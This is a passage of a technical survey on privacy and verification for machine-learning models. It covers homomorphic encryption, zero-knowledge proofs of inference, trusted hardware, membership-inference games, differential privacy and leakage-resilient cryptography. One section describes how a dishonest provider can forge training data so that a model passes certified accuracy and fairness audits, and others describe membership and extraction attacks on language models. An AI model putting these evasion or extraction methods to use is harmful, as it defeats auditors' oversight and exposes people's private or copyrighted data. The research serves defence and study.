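Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client encrypts its data, the server adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the result. Schemes that allow both operations usually rely on the hardness of lattice problems and hide each message with a little random noise. Every operation increases the noise, especially multiplication, and if there is too much noise, the client can't decrypt the result. The server therefore has to keep the computation short or periodically run a slow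 step that reduces the noise. In many schemes it also has to use polynomial approximations for steps such as comparisons, which slightly changes the model's answers.

Researchers have run language models under both methods. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), both still add significant overhead to ordinary computation, and a large part of multiparty computation's overhead is communication between the parties.

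### Proofs of inference and training

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot see which model answers. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues point out that a provider may secretly use a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds two other threats, a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the customer.

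A proof of inference addresses all three. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider cannot later match it to different ones. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on the customer's prompt. A sound proof system makes it infeasible to prove a false statement. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing from it except that the statement is true.

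The customer can check the proof without repeating the computation. Many systems use sumcheck, a method for checking that a polynomial's values at a huge number of points add up to a claimed total.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number and substitutes it for that variable. The polynomial's value there becomes the new total to check.
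4. They repeat this for each remaining variable, until the verifier has to check only one value of the original polynomial.

A sum over a billion points takes about 30 rounds. If the original total is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the random number almost certainly leaves the prover with another false total to defend.

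These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (November 2025) quoted a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for one system on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and called the overhead of such proofs prohibitive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for another system, zkLLM, to prove a complete inference by the same model.

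Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 processor in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

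*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), from the same month, takes 92.5 seconds to prove the inference of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on a 4,096-token sequence. Solberg reports that the proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

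Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as producing it, so few providers will prove every reply, but proving a random sample may be enough. Suppose the provider commits to its model and keeps its replies, and the customer later picks one in a thousand at random for the provider to prove. This adds about 7% to the provider's computing bill. A provider that used a cheaper model for 5,000 replies would have a more than 99% chance of being caught.

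The proof covers an integer-only version of the model, so it is meaningful only if the provider serves that version. Both systems make this replacement because ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server handles at once. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same next token first as the original does at 86.3% of positions. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, also notes that FlashProve by default proves only one token per proof, and that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one.

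The proof system itself may have gaps. The FlashProve team proved their protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

Much faster checks are possible if we assume more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. Security depends on what the paper calls separability assumptions about neural networks, rather than on the hardness of a mathematical problem.

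Developers can also prove how they trained a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's smaller configuration, each training step takes 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours on one machine. A laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a full training run.

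### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change the code or its data. The chip also signs a statement of which code it is running, called an attestation. The isolation can protect the prompt and the weights during inference, when ordinary encryption no longer does. This approach also takes much less computation than a proof, because the chip runs the model more or less as usual.

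With trusted hardware, the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the physical chip, and Juels and Koushanfar note that researchers have repeatedly broken such environments through side channels. Unlike a mathematical proof of inference, trusted hardware also depends on who owns the machine, because an owner with time and a laboratory can attack the chip directly.

### A hospital sends an encrypted scan

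Suppose a hospital wants a remote company's classifier to look for tumours in a chest scan, but is not allowed to show the company the scan. The hospital encrypts the scan homomorphically and sends the ciphertext. The company runs its classifier on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer, which the hospital decrypts to get "tumour, 97%".

The company handles only ciphertexts. If it could distinguish two patients' scans of the same size, it could win the encryption game, so the usual proof by reduction applies without change.

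The proof assumes that the company never learns what its ciphertexts decrypt to. Homomorphic encryption cannot be secure in the stricter game that allows decryption requests, because the adversary can add an encryption of zero to the challenge ciphertext and request the decryption of the result, which is a different ciphertext of the same message. A dishonest company could exploit the same weakness by returning an answer that decrypts to nonsense only if the patient has a pacemaker. If the hospital then sends the scan again, the company learns that the patient has one.

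Even if encryption hides the scan perfectly, it doesn't limit what the hospital learns from the answers. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so a hospital employee could submit a particular patient's scan and guess from the model's 97% confidence whether that patient was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, works equally well on encrypted queries because the employee gets the same answer. Encryption may make it harder to stop, since the company can no longer inspect the queries for suspicious patterns. Having scanners sign their images would prevent the employee from submitting an invented scan, but it wouldn't stop this attack because the scan is real.

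Encryption also doesn't show that the answer is right. The company could save money by sending back an encryption of "no tumour" every time. A proof of inference would stop it from departing from the model f it committed to, because the proof establishes that y = f(x). But the proof provides no evidence that f finds tumours, and it would be valid even if f answered "no tumour" to every input.

### How a dishonest provider can pass a certified audit

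One remedy is to have an auditor test the model and to prove in zero knowledge that the committed model passed. However, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can often pass such an audit with a terrible model, without breaking any of the cryptography.

In the attacked schemes, the auditor sends the provider a set of test cases, the provider commits to a model, and the two run a zero-knowledge proof that the model is, for example, at least 95% accurate on those cases. The proof certifies accuracy on the audit set, but the auditor wants to know the accuracy on the population the cases came from. Accuracy on the audit set implies accuracy on the population only if the model doesn't depend on the audit set, and that assumption fails when the provider sees the audit set before committing.

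Luck and colleagues write the attack as a game.

1. The challenger draws an audit set at random from the population and gives it to the adversary.
2. The adversary outputs a model and a training set.
3. The challenger runs the audit.
4. The adversary wins if the model passes, lacks the desired property on the population as a whole, and serves the adversary's own purpose.

Luck and colleagues' running example is an insurance company that wants to deny more than 90% of claims while passing an accuracy audit. The company forges training data that include each claim in the audit set with the correct decision, plus copies that differ very slightly in one feature and are labelled "deny". It then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, until the tree fits these data exactly. Luck and colleagues prove that the tree will decide every audit case correctly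 and deny every claim that isn't almost identical to an audit case.

Requiring a zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't stop the attack, because the company did train its model by the standard method and can prove it.

Tests of the attack used six public data sets, including employment and credit records, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 cases. In one version, a model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh cases, which is worse than guessing because this version deliberately trains the model to give wrong answers. The insurer's version, which is more realistic, used employment data in place of claims. The model's denial rate stayed close to an honestly trained model's on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh cases.

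The same approach defeats fairness audits. One common measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. On three data sets, with sex as the protected attribute, Luck and colleagues trained models for which this difference was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1, the maximum, on new cases.

The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Over ten runs on the employment data, networks averaged 88.82% on the audit set and 69.83% on fresh cases. The gap is large, but an auditor who required 95% would have rejected the networks. The proof covers only decision trees, although the attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees.

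An auditor might try to catch the forgery by testing whether the training data and the audit data come from the same population. Luck and colleagues defeated two standard tests, one comparing averages and one comparing variances, by adding more copies of the audit set to the training data. The forged data matched the audit data more closely than honest data did. A suspiciously close match could be a warning sign, but the attacker can make the match less close at some extra risk of failing the audit.

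Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public data set, an option their designers suggest. They stress that the schemes are not technically broken. One scheme, for decision trees, still guarantees that a provider cannot prove a false accuracy figure for a given data set.

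Their repair changes the order of events. The provider commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only then do they run the proof. The provider can no longer fit the model to the test. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, and passes any model whose error on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. Then a model whose true error is above t + 2δ passes with probability at most

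2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is less than one in a thousand. If t is 5%, the auditor passes models that get up to 7% of the test cases wrong, and can be confident that a passing model has a true error rate of at most 9%. The bound is for a single attempt, so the auditor also has to limit how often a provider can retry.

Fairness audits need more data, because the bound depends on the size of the smaller group. With 1,000 people in that group and δ = 0.02, the formula gives a bound above 1 on the probability, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 10,400 people from the smaller group alone.

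The auditor also needs new cases for every audit, since the provider sees the old ones during the proof. New tumour scans with reliable diagnoses could be expensive to get. Luck and colleagues suggest using multiparty computation to hide the cases from the provider, or auditing continuously on customers' real queries.

Even the repaired certificate covers only an average over one population. It wouldn't apply to a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients. It also wouldn't reveal a backdoor triggered only by a pattern that ordinary scans don't contain, because a random sample would almost never include that pattern.

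One of the attacks described by Luck and colleagues has no fix yet. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence a model, and some providers certify it by proving that they followed a training method designed to achieve it. The method assumes that each person appears only once in the training data. A provider can therefore weaken someone's protection by including many copies of their record, and the proof will still be valid. Fresh test cases don't prevent this, because the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key, and that the provider could prove that no key appears twice. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop forgeries other than copying.

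## How is leakage of training data defined and measured?

Membership inference means learning whether a record was in a model's training data. If the developer trained the model only on scans of people with tuberculosis, learning that a patient's scan was included reveals the diagnosis, even if the model never outputs the scan. Researchers have defined this and several other kinds of leakage as security games. Since 2025 they have also run experiments close to these games on language models with up to a billion weights.

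### The membership inference game

In *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) collected the games that other researchers had proposed and found many that looked alike but differed in ways that changed their meaning. The basic membership game comes from Yeom and colleagues.

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population D. These are the training set, S.
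2. It flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, it picks a record z at random from S. On tails, it draws a fresh z from D.
4. It trains a model on S.
5. The adversary receives the model, z, n, the training algorithm and a description of D, and guesses how the coin fell.

Advantage has the same definition as in the encryption game. Here it equals the true-positive rate (how often the adversary answers "member" when z is a member) minus the false-positive rate (how often it answers "member" when z is not).

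The adversary gets D because real attackers often have similar data, which they can use to train their own models and learn how a model behaves on records it was trained on. In the black-box version of the game, the challenger keeps the model and answers the adversary's queries, possibly up to a fixed number. Most of these games don't limit the adversary's computing time. They also have no security parameter, so nobody expects the advantage to become negligible.

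Line 3 allows the fresh record to be in S as well. Some researchers rule this out by drawing it only from outside S, but then an adversary can gain an advantage without using the model. Suppose half of all records in the population are the same blank form, and many other records share the remaining probability equally. The adversary answers "member" whenever z is the blank form. A member is blank half the time. A non-member can be blank only if no blank form is in S, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The adversary's advantage is therefore more than 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ, or practically one half, even though the model has leaked nothing. In the original game, non-members are also blank half the time, so the same strategy has an advantage of zero.

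### Four other games

Salem and colleagues describe four other goals in the same format. In all five basic games the adversary has the model itself.

| Game | Training data | What else the adversary gets | How it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Random | One record | It says correctly whether the record was in the training set |
| Attribute inference | Random | Part of one record | It fills in the missing part |
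| Property inference | Random, from one of two populations | A description of both populations | It names the right population |
| Reconstruction | Fixed, except for one secret record | All the other records | It outputs the secret record, within a permitted error |
| Differential privacy distinguishability | Chosen by the adversary, except that a coin picks one of its two candidate records | Everything it chose | It names the candidate that the coin picked |

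Attribute inference needs a careful baseline. A model of lung disease may show that patients with a certain cough are usually smokers, and anyone can then guess that a stranger with the cough smokes. That guess relies on medical knowledge, so it doesn't count as leakage of the stranger's record. The game therefore keeps the coin flip that decides whether the target is a member of the training set, and the advantage is the adversary's success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members.

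Property inference concerns the data set as a whole. An adversary might want to know what share of the patients in a medical data set were women, or which test environment produced the examples for a malware detector.

The games also differ in how the challenge is chosen. If the challenger picks it at random, the game measures average risk. If it is fixed before the game starts, the game measures the risk to one individual, and if the adversary picks it, the game measures the worst case. The average risk can be far below the worst case. For example, if a model reveals nothing about 9,999 patients but always reveals whether one patient with a very unusual scan was in the data, the average advantage is 0.0001 and the worst-case advantage is 1.

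### Which guarantees imply which

Salem and colleagues determined whether security in one game implies security in the other for each pair of games. Security against the distinguisher in the last row implies security against membership inference and attribute inference, and under extra conditions it also implies security against reconstruction.

The proof for membership inference is a short reduction that turns any membership adversary into a distinguisher. The distinguisher draws n − 1 records from D, draws two more as its candidates, z₀ and z₁, and submits them all. When it receives the trained model, it passes the model and z₀ to the membership adversary and copies the adversary's answer. Depending on the coin, z₀ is either a member or a fresh record from D, as in the usual membership game, so the distinguisher has the same advantage as the adversary. If no distinguisher can have an advantage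 above 0.05, no membership adversary can either.

Conversely, security against membership inference does not imply security against distinguishing or reconstruction. In a simple counterexample, each record is a random bit and the "model" is the sum of all n bits. Suppose n is 10,000 and the sum is 5,032. A membership adversary that sees this sum and a single bit learns almost nothing about whether the bit was included, because the randomness of the other bits swamps the effect of one. Salem and colleagues prove that its advantage is at most 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. But a distinguisher chose the other 9,999 bits, so it can subtract them from the sum to recover the last one, which gives it an advantage of 1. The same subtraction wins the reconstruction game.

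The sum also shows how property inference differs from the other games. If each bit is 1 with probability 50% in one population and 55% in the other, the expected totals are 5,000 and 5,500. The typical random variation is only about 50, so anyone who sees the total can tell the populations apart. Adding enough noise to hide a single bit barely changes this.

Some implications hold in theory but are too weak to use. Security against reconstruction implies security against membership inference when the other records are random, but the bound gets worse by a factor equal to the number of possible records. For records made of 30 yes-or-no answers, that factor is about a billion.

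### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm, and it limits what any distinguisher can achieve. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every two data sets that differ in one record and every set E of possible models,

Pr[the first data set gives a model in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the second gives a model in E].

When ε is small, the two data sets lead to nearly the same distribution of models. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Developers usually achieve it by limiting how much each example can change the weights in one training step, then adding random noise to the step.

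The bound on advantage takes only a few lines. Let t be the adversary's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The models that make it answer "member" are one possible E, and the models that make it answer "non-member" are another, so

t ≤ e^ε × f  and  1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − t).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + (t − f) ≤ e^ε × (1 − (t − f)), and since t − f is the advantage,

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

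| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible success rate | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 0.1 is a strong guarantee, but language models rarely get anything close to it. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained from the start with ε = 2 and a negligible δ. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning a model with ε = 8 and ε = 16. At ε = 8, the bound permits an attack that is almost never wrong. The bound applies even to an adversary who knows every other record. Real attacks may be much less accurate, but that protection comes from the attackers' difficulties, and the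 theorem adds very little to it.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document counts as several records. Repeated sequences also count separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. In general, k copies multiply ε by k. For a sequence with seven copies, ε rises from 2 to 14, which weakens the guarantee and raises the highest possible advantage from 0.76 to 0.999998.

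### Why accuracy is a poor measure of an attack

Suppose one attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and answers "non-member" for everyone else. On a test set that is half members, its accuracy is 50.5%, which is close to guessing. Another attack is right 60% of the time for each person but is never certain. The first attack is worse for the people it identifies. Salem and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

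False positives also matter because most candidates are usually non-members. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that catches 3.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 79% of the documents it flags are members. That share falls to 17% if 5% of candidates are members, and to 0.8% if 0.2% are.

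Many papers also report the AUC, which is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is convenient for comparing attacks, but it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, so an attack with a decent AUC can still have a very low true-positive rate when few false positives are allowed.

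### Membership inference on language models

Researchers have often tested attacks on language models by drawing members of the training data from before data collection ended and non-members from after it. Old and new documents differ in ways unrelated to the model, so an attack can do well on such a test just by telling old documents from new ones. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, whose simple classifiers beat the best published attacks on several of these tests without any access to the model.

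Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test that avoids this in *OLMo-Detect*. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They matched members to non-members by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality, then checked that a classifier using only the words could not tell the two groups apart better than chance. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, so a badly built test can greatly overstate or understate how well an attack works.

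Most of those attacks used little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack using much more would succeed. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of a large collection of web text. For each document, the attack compares models trained on it with models that were not, then checks which group the target model resembles. With 128 such reference models and one pass over the usual amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Repeating data made the attack more successful, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

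Banaei and colleagues came closest to playing the membership game on a real training run. They repeated a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, using the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with documents of their own. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to include. Unlike any real attacker, they had an almost identical model trained without the inserted documents, from the Allen Institute's original run, and used it as the comparison.

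Even so, training on a document once left little usable evidence about that document. On 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, the AUC was 0.767, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was the 3.8% mentioned above. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this rate to 8.8%. Attacks without a comparison model reached an AUC of at most 0.566. That is lower than Shi and colleagues' 0.68, possibly because they did not match documents by difficulty and their best results came from curated maths problems.

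There are three important exceptions to this reassuring picture.

- **Short posts.** With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers.
- **Repeated documents.** For papers that went in once, twice, four times and eight times, the attack caught 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%. These figures are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.
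- **Collections.** Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An attacker who used an earlier public checkpoint for comparison would need 87.

A publisher with a few dozen articles in the training data is therefore much better placed to show that a developer used its work than a blogger with one post, provided the publisher also has similar articles that the developer certainly did not use. Without those articles for comparison, it could easily accuse a developer wrongly. Banaei and colleagues found that papers they had left out of the training data also became more likely under the new model, because the data included other papers on similar subjects. This shift was larger than the effect of including a paper in the data.

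### Extracting memorised text

Extraction is the practical form of reconstruction. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Sinha and colleagues ran this test on about a million samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when they allowed small differences. They did detect it in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

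Exact matching misses near-verbatim copies of training data, which can still harm a copyright holder or a patient. For one passage, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives a probability of 0 that the model produces the exact text and 0.863 that it produces a version within five edits.

Average rates can also hide severe cases. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported that its Gemini 2 models memorise long text at a much lower rate than its earlier models, and that it saw no personal information in the memorised outputs. In experiments in the summer of 2025, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 the opening of the first Harry Potter book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the book nearly word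 for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without needing to bypass either model's safeguards. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The two findings are compatible because Google measured an average over its training data, while Ahmed and colleagues picked a book they already suspected was heavily memorised.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models memorised some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers had expected in the worst case. They also reconstructed one book from a single short prompt. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, in copies and quotations, which would fit the effect of repetition on membership inference.

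A document can also be easy to identify as training data but very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. The easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer whose model passes an extraction test therefore still has to run a membership test.

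### Does confidentiality defeat learning?

Villa and colleagues argue that a model cannot both learn from its data and be secure in the distinguishability game. Their example is a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures which animals are cats and which are dogs. They assume that the training algorithm would learn equally well if everyone called cats "dogs" and dogs "cats".

1. Trained on correct labels, the classifier names a new picture correctly with probability p.
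2. Swap the labels one picture at a time. After n swaps every label is wrong, and the classifier gives the correct name with probability at most 1 − p.
3. The n swaps together lowered this probability by at least 2p − 1, so at least one of them lowered it by (2p − 1)/n or more.
4. A distinguisher submits that picture with its two possible labels as the candidates, tests the trained model on a new picture, and guesses from the answer. Its advantage is at least (2p − 1)/n.

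If no distinguisher has an advantage above A, it follows that

p ≤ 1/2 + nA/2.

(Villa and colleagues don't double the advantage, so the last term in their version isn't divided by 2.) In cryptography, A would be negligible and n can grow no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter, so nA would also be negligible and the classifier would be hardly better than a coin flip. The proof works for that standard of security, given the assumption about names.

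The formula does not give a useful bound for differential privacy at a fixed, moderate ε. With 10,000 pictures and ε = 1, A can be as high as 0.46, so the formula limits p to about 2,311, but p is a probability and can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound is informative only when A is below 1/n, which for 10,000 pictures requires an ε of about 0.0002 or less.

A simple algorithm shows that learning is possible at a much larger ε. Suppose a program can already sort pictures into two kinds and only has to learn which name goes with which kind. It counts how many of 1,000 labelled pictures support each of the two possible assignments, subtracts one count from the other, adds random noise and uses the sign of the result to choose between them. Changing one record moves the difference by at most 2, so Laplace noise with a typical size of 20 gives ε = 0.1, and no distinguisher can have an advantage above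 0.05. If all the labels are right, the records together produce a difference of 1,000, which the noise would almost never reverse, so the program still learns the names.

The argument still establishes a minimum amount of leakage. A classifier that is right 95% of the time after training on 10,000 pictures must give some distinguisher an advantage of at least 0.00009. This minimum rules out the kind of secrecy that encryption provides, but most patients would probably accept leakage that small.

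Villa and colleagues also call the game overkill because it treats every record as confidential. They would rather handle confidential data separately during training, remove it beforehand, or stop the model from revealing it. They acknowledge that each of these options requires identifying the confidential data, which is itself a hard classification problem.

Differential privacy still lowers a model's quality at the values of ε that developers use. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, scores 11.2% on a test of trivia questions. Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scores 39.8%, and the slightly larger GPT-2 from 2019 scores 6.0%. On easy science questions, VaultGemma scores 51.8%, Gemma 3 71.3% and GPT-2 51.1%. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma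 about five years behind models trained without differential privacy in usefulness.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how private fine-tuning affects a model's ability to learn facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent for the model to know. They then had it write articles on those topics and used an automatic checker to measure the share of claims that were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that share from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. The differences are modest, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 may be due to chance, but human raters saw the same pattern. When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they made something up instead of leaving it out.

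Ramesh and colleagues also found that a model trained with differential privacy learned a fact only if that fact appeared several times in the data. Differential privacy is intended to keep a model from learning a diagnosis that appears in a single patient's record, but it also keeps the model from learning a rare side effect that appears in a single case report, which a doctor might need it to know.

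## What does leakage-resistant design mean for a model?

In the encryption game, the adversary learns about the key only through its oracle's answers, but real machines also leak information physically. A chip's power use, running time and radiation all depend on the values it is processing, and an attacker with the right equipment can read a bit from a smartcard by touching a metal needle to the wire that carries it. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits*, use the term "secrecy assumption" for the belief that no such leakage occurs. Micali and Reyzin (2003), in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, point out that physical attacks break systems whose mathematics is sound.

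In leakage-resilient cryptography, the security game gives the attacker some leaked information, and the goal is to prove that the system is still secure. Some of this carries over to models, where it can keep a few measurements of a chip from revealing weights or inputs. But a thief can use weights that are only roughly right, and a model's answers leak information even if the hardware leaks nothing.

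### Leakage functions and bounded leakage

A leakage function describes mathematically the partial information about a secret that reaches the attacker. In the version that Alwen, Dodis and Wichs survey in *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, the attacker chooses the function. The attacker submits an efficient program h that outputs one bit, the challenger runs h on the secret key and returns the answer, and they repeat this up to ℓ times. The attacker can ask for the 17th bit of the key, or whether the key has more 1s than 0s, and can base each request on earlier answers. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict which side channel a real attacker will find. The limit ℓ has to be smaller than the number of bits in the key, or the attacker could ask for the whole key.

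A few leaked bits never help much in recovering a key, because an attacker without the leak could guess them. A guess at ten bits is right once in 1,024 tries, so leaking ten bits multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most 1,024. Larger leaks can break a badly designed scheme. If a password system has a 1,000-bit key but uses only the first 100 bits, an attacker who learns those 100 bits has broken it.

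Alwen and colleagues describe a design that tolerates much larger leaks. Suppose a server stores a 256-bit value computed from a client's 2,560-bit key. On average, about 2²³⁰⁴ keys produce the same value, and any of them would let the client in. The security proof is a reduction that assumes someone who has one such key cannot feasibly find another.

1. Algorithm B receives one valid key and has to find a second one that matches the same value.
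2. B runs the password attacker A and answers all its leakage requests correctly, which it can do because it holds a real key.
3. A learns up to 2,176 bits and outputs a valid key.
4. A still has at least 128 bits of uncertainty about which key B holds, so its answer is a different key except with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. B has now found a second key.

The system therefore remains secure when 85% of its key leaks. The second step is the important one because in many ordinary reductions B doesn't know the key, so it can't answer A's leakage requests.

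For encryption, the leakage must also stop before the adversary sees the challenge ciphertext. Otherwise the adversary could ask for a function that decrypts the ciphertext and outputs 0 if the message is m₀, and a single leaked bit would win the game.

### Refreshing the key

If a device leaks a little every time it is used, the total leakage will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues solve this in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* by regularly replacing the secret key while keeping the public key the same.

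1. The challenger generates both keys and publishes the public one.
2. The adversary submits leakage functions and receives their outputs, up to a fixed fraction of the key's length.
3. The challenger replaces the secret key with a new one that decrypts the same messages, then erases the old one. The adversary's leakage allowance starts again, except that anything it learns during the replacement counts against both the old allowance and the new one.
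4. The adversary repeats the last two steps as often as it likes.
5. It submits two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was.

One scheme tolerates the leakage of almost half the key in each period, and another tolerates almost all of it under a less standard assumption. The total leakage has no limit because the key changes each period, and half of Monday's key and half of Tuesday's do not make a whole key. However, the device has to erase old keys completely, because an adversary could read more of Monday's key every day if it stayed in memory.

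The replacement step is harder to protect. Brakerski and colleagues' scheme tolerates only a very small leak during that step, but *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Windows on Theory, 2012) mentions a later scheme by Lewko, Lewko and Waters that allows a bounded leak during every replacement.

Micali and Reyzin assumed instead that data can leak only while the device is computing with it, an assumption known as "only computation leaks". A designer can then leave part of the key untouched for a while and use it to refresh the rest. Kalai and Chen (2011) explain in *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* that this assumption is a separate choice from whether the leakage happens once or continually. The assumption may suit power measurements, but it fails against malware and against cold boot attacks, which recover keys from a computer's memory whether or not the computer is using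 them.

### Masking

The probing model of Ishai and colleagues limits the attacker to reading t wires of a circuit in each clock cycle. Their defense is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares so that observing a few of them reveals nothing about the value. The clinic in the earlier multiparty computation example split its data between two servers in the same way, but here all the shares are inside one chip.

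Suppose a chip must multiply one bit of a secret weight, a = 1, by one bit of a secret input, b = 1, without putting a or b on a wire.

1. It holds a as two shares, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, whose exclusive-or is 1. It holds b as b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.
2. It draws a random bit, z = 1.
3. It computes the first share of the result: c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1.
4. It computes the second share: c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((z ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁) = 0 ⊕ ((1 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 1) = 0.
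5. The two shares combine to 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, which is the correct product.

If the chip splits a and b into shares independently, a single probe reveals nothing about either, because each wire carries a share, a product of one share of a and one share of b, or a value hidden by z.

The order of operations matters because if the chip computed a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ before adding z, the wire holding the result would always carry 0 when a and b are both 0, and a random bit otherwise. An attacker who read a 1 there would know that a and b are not both 0.

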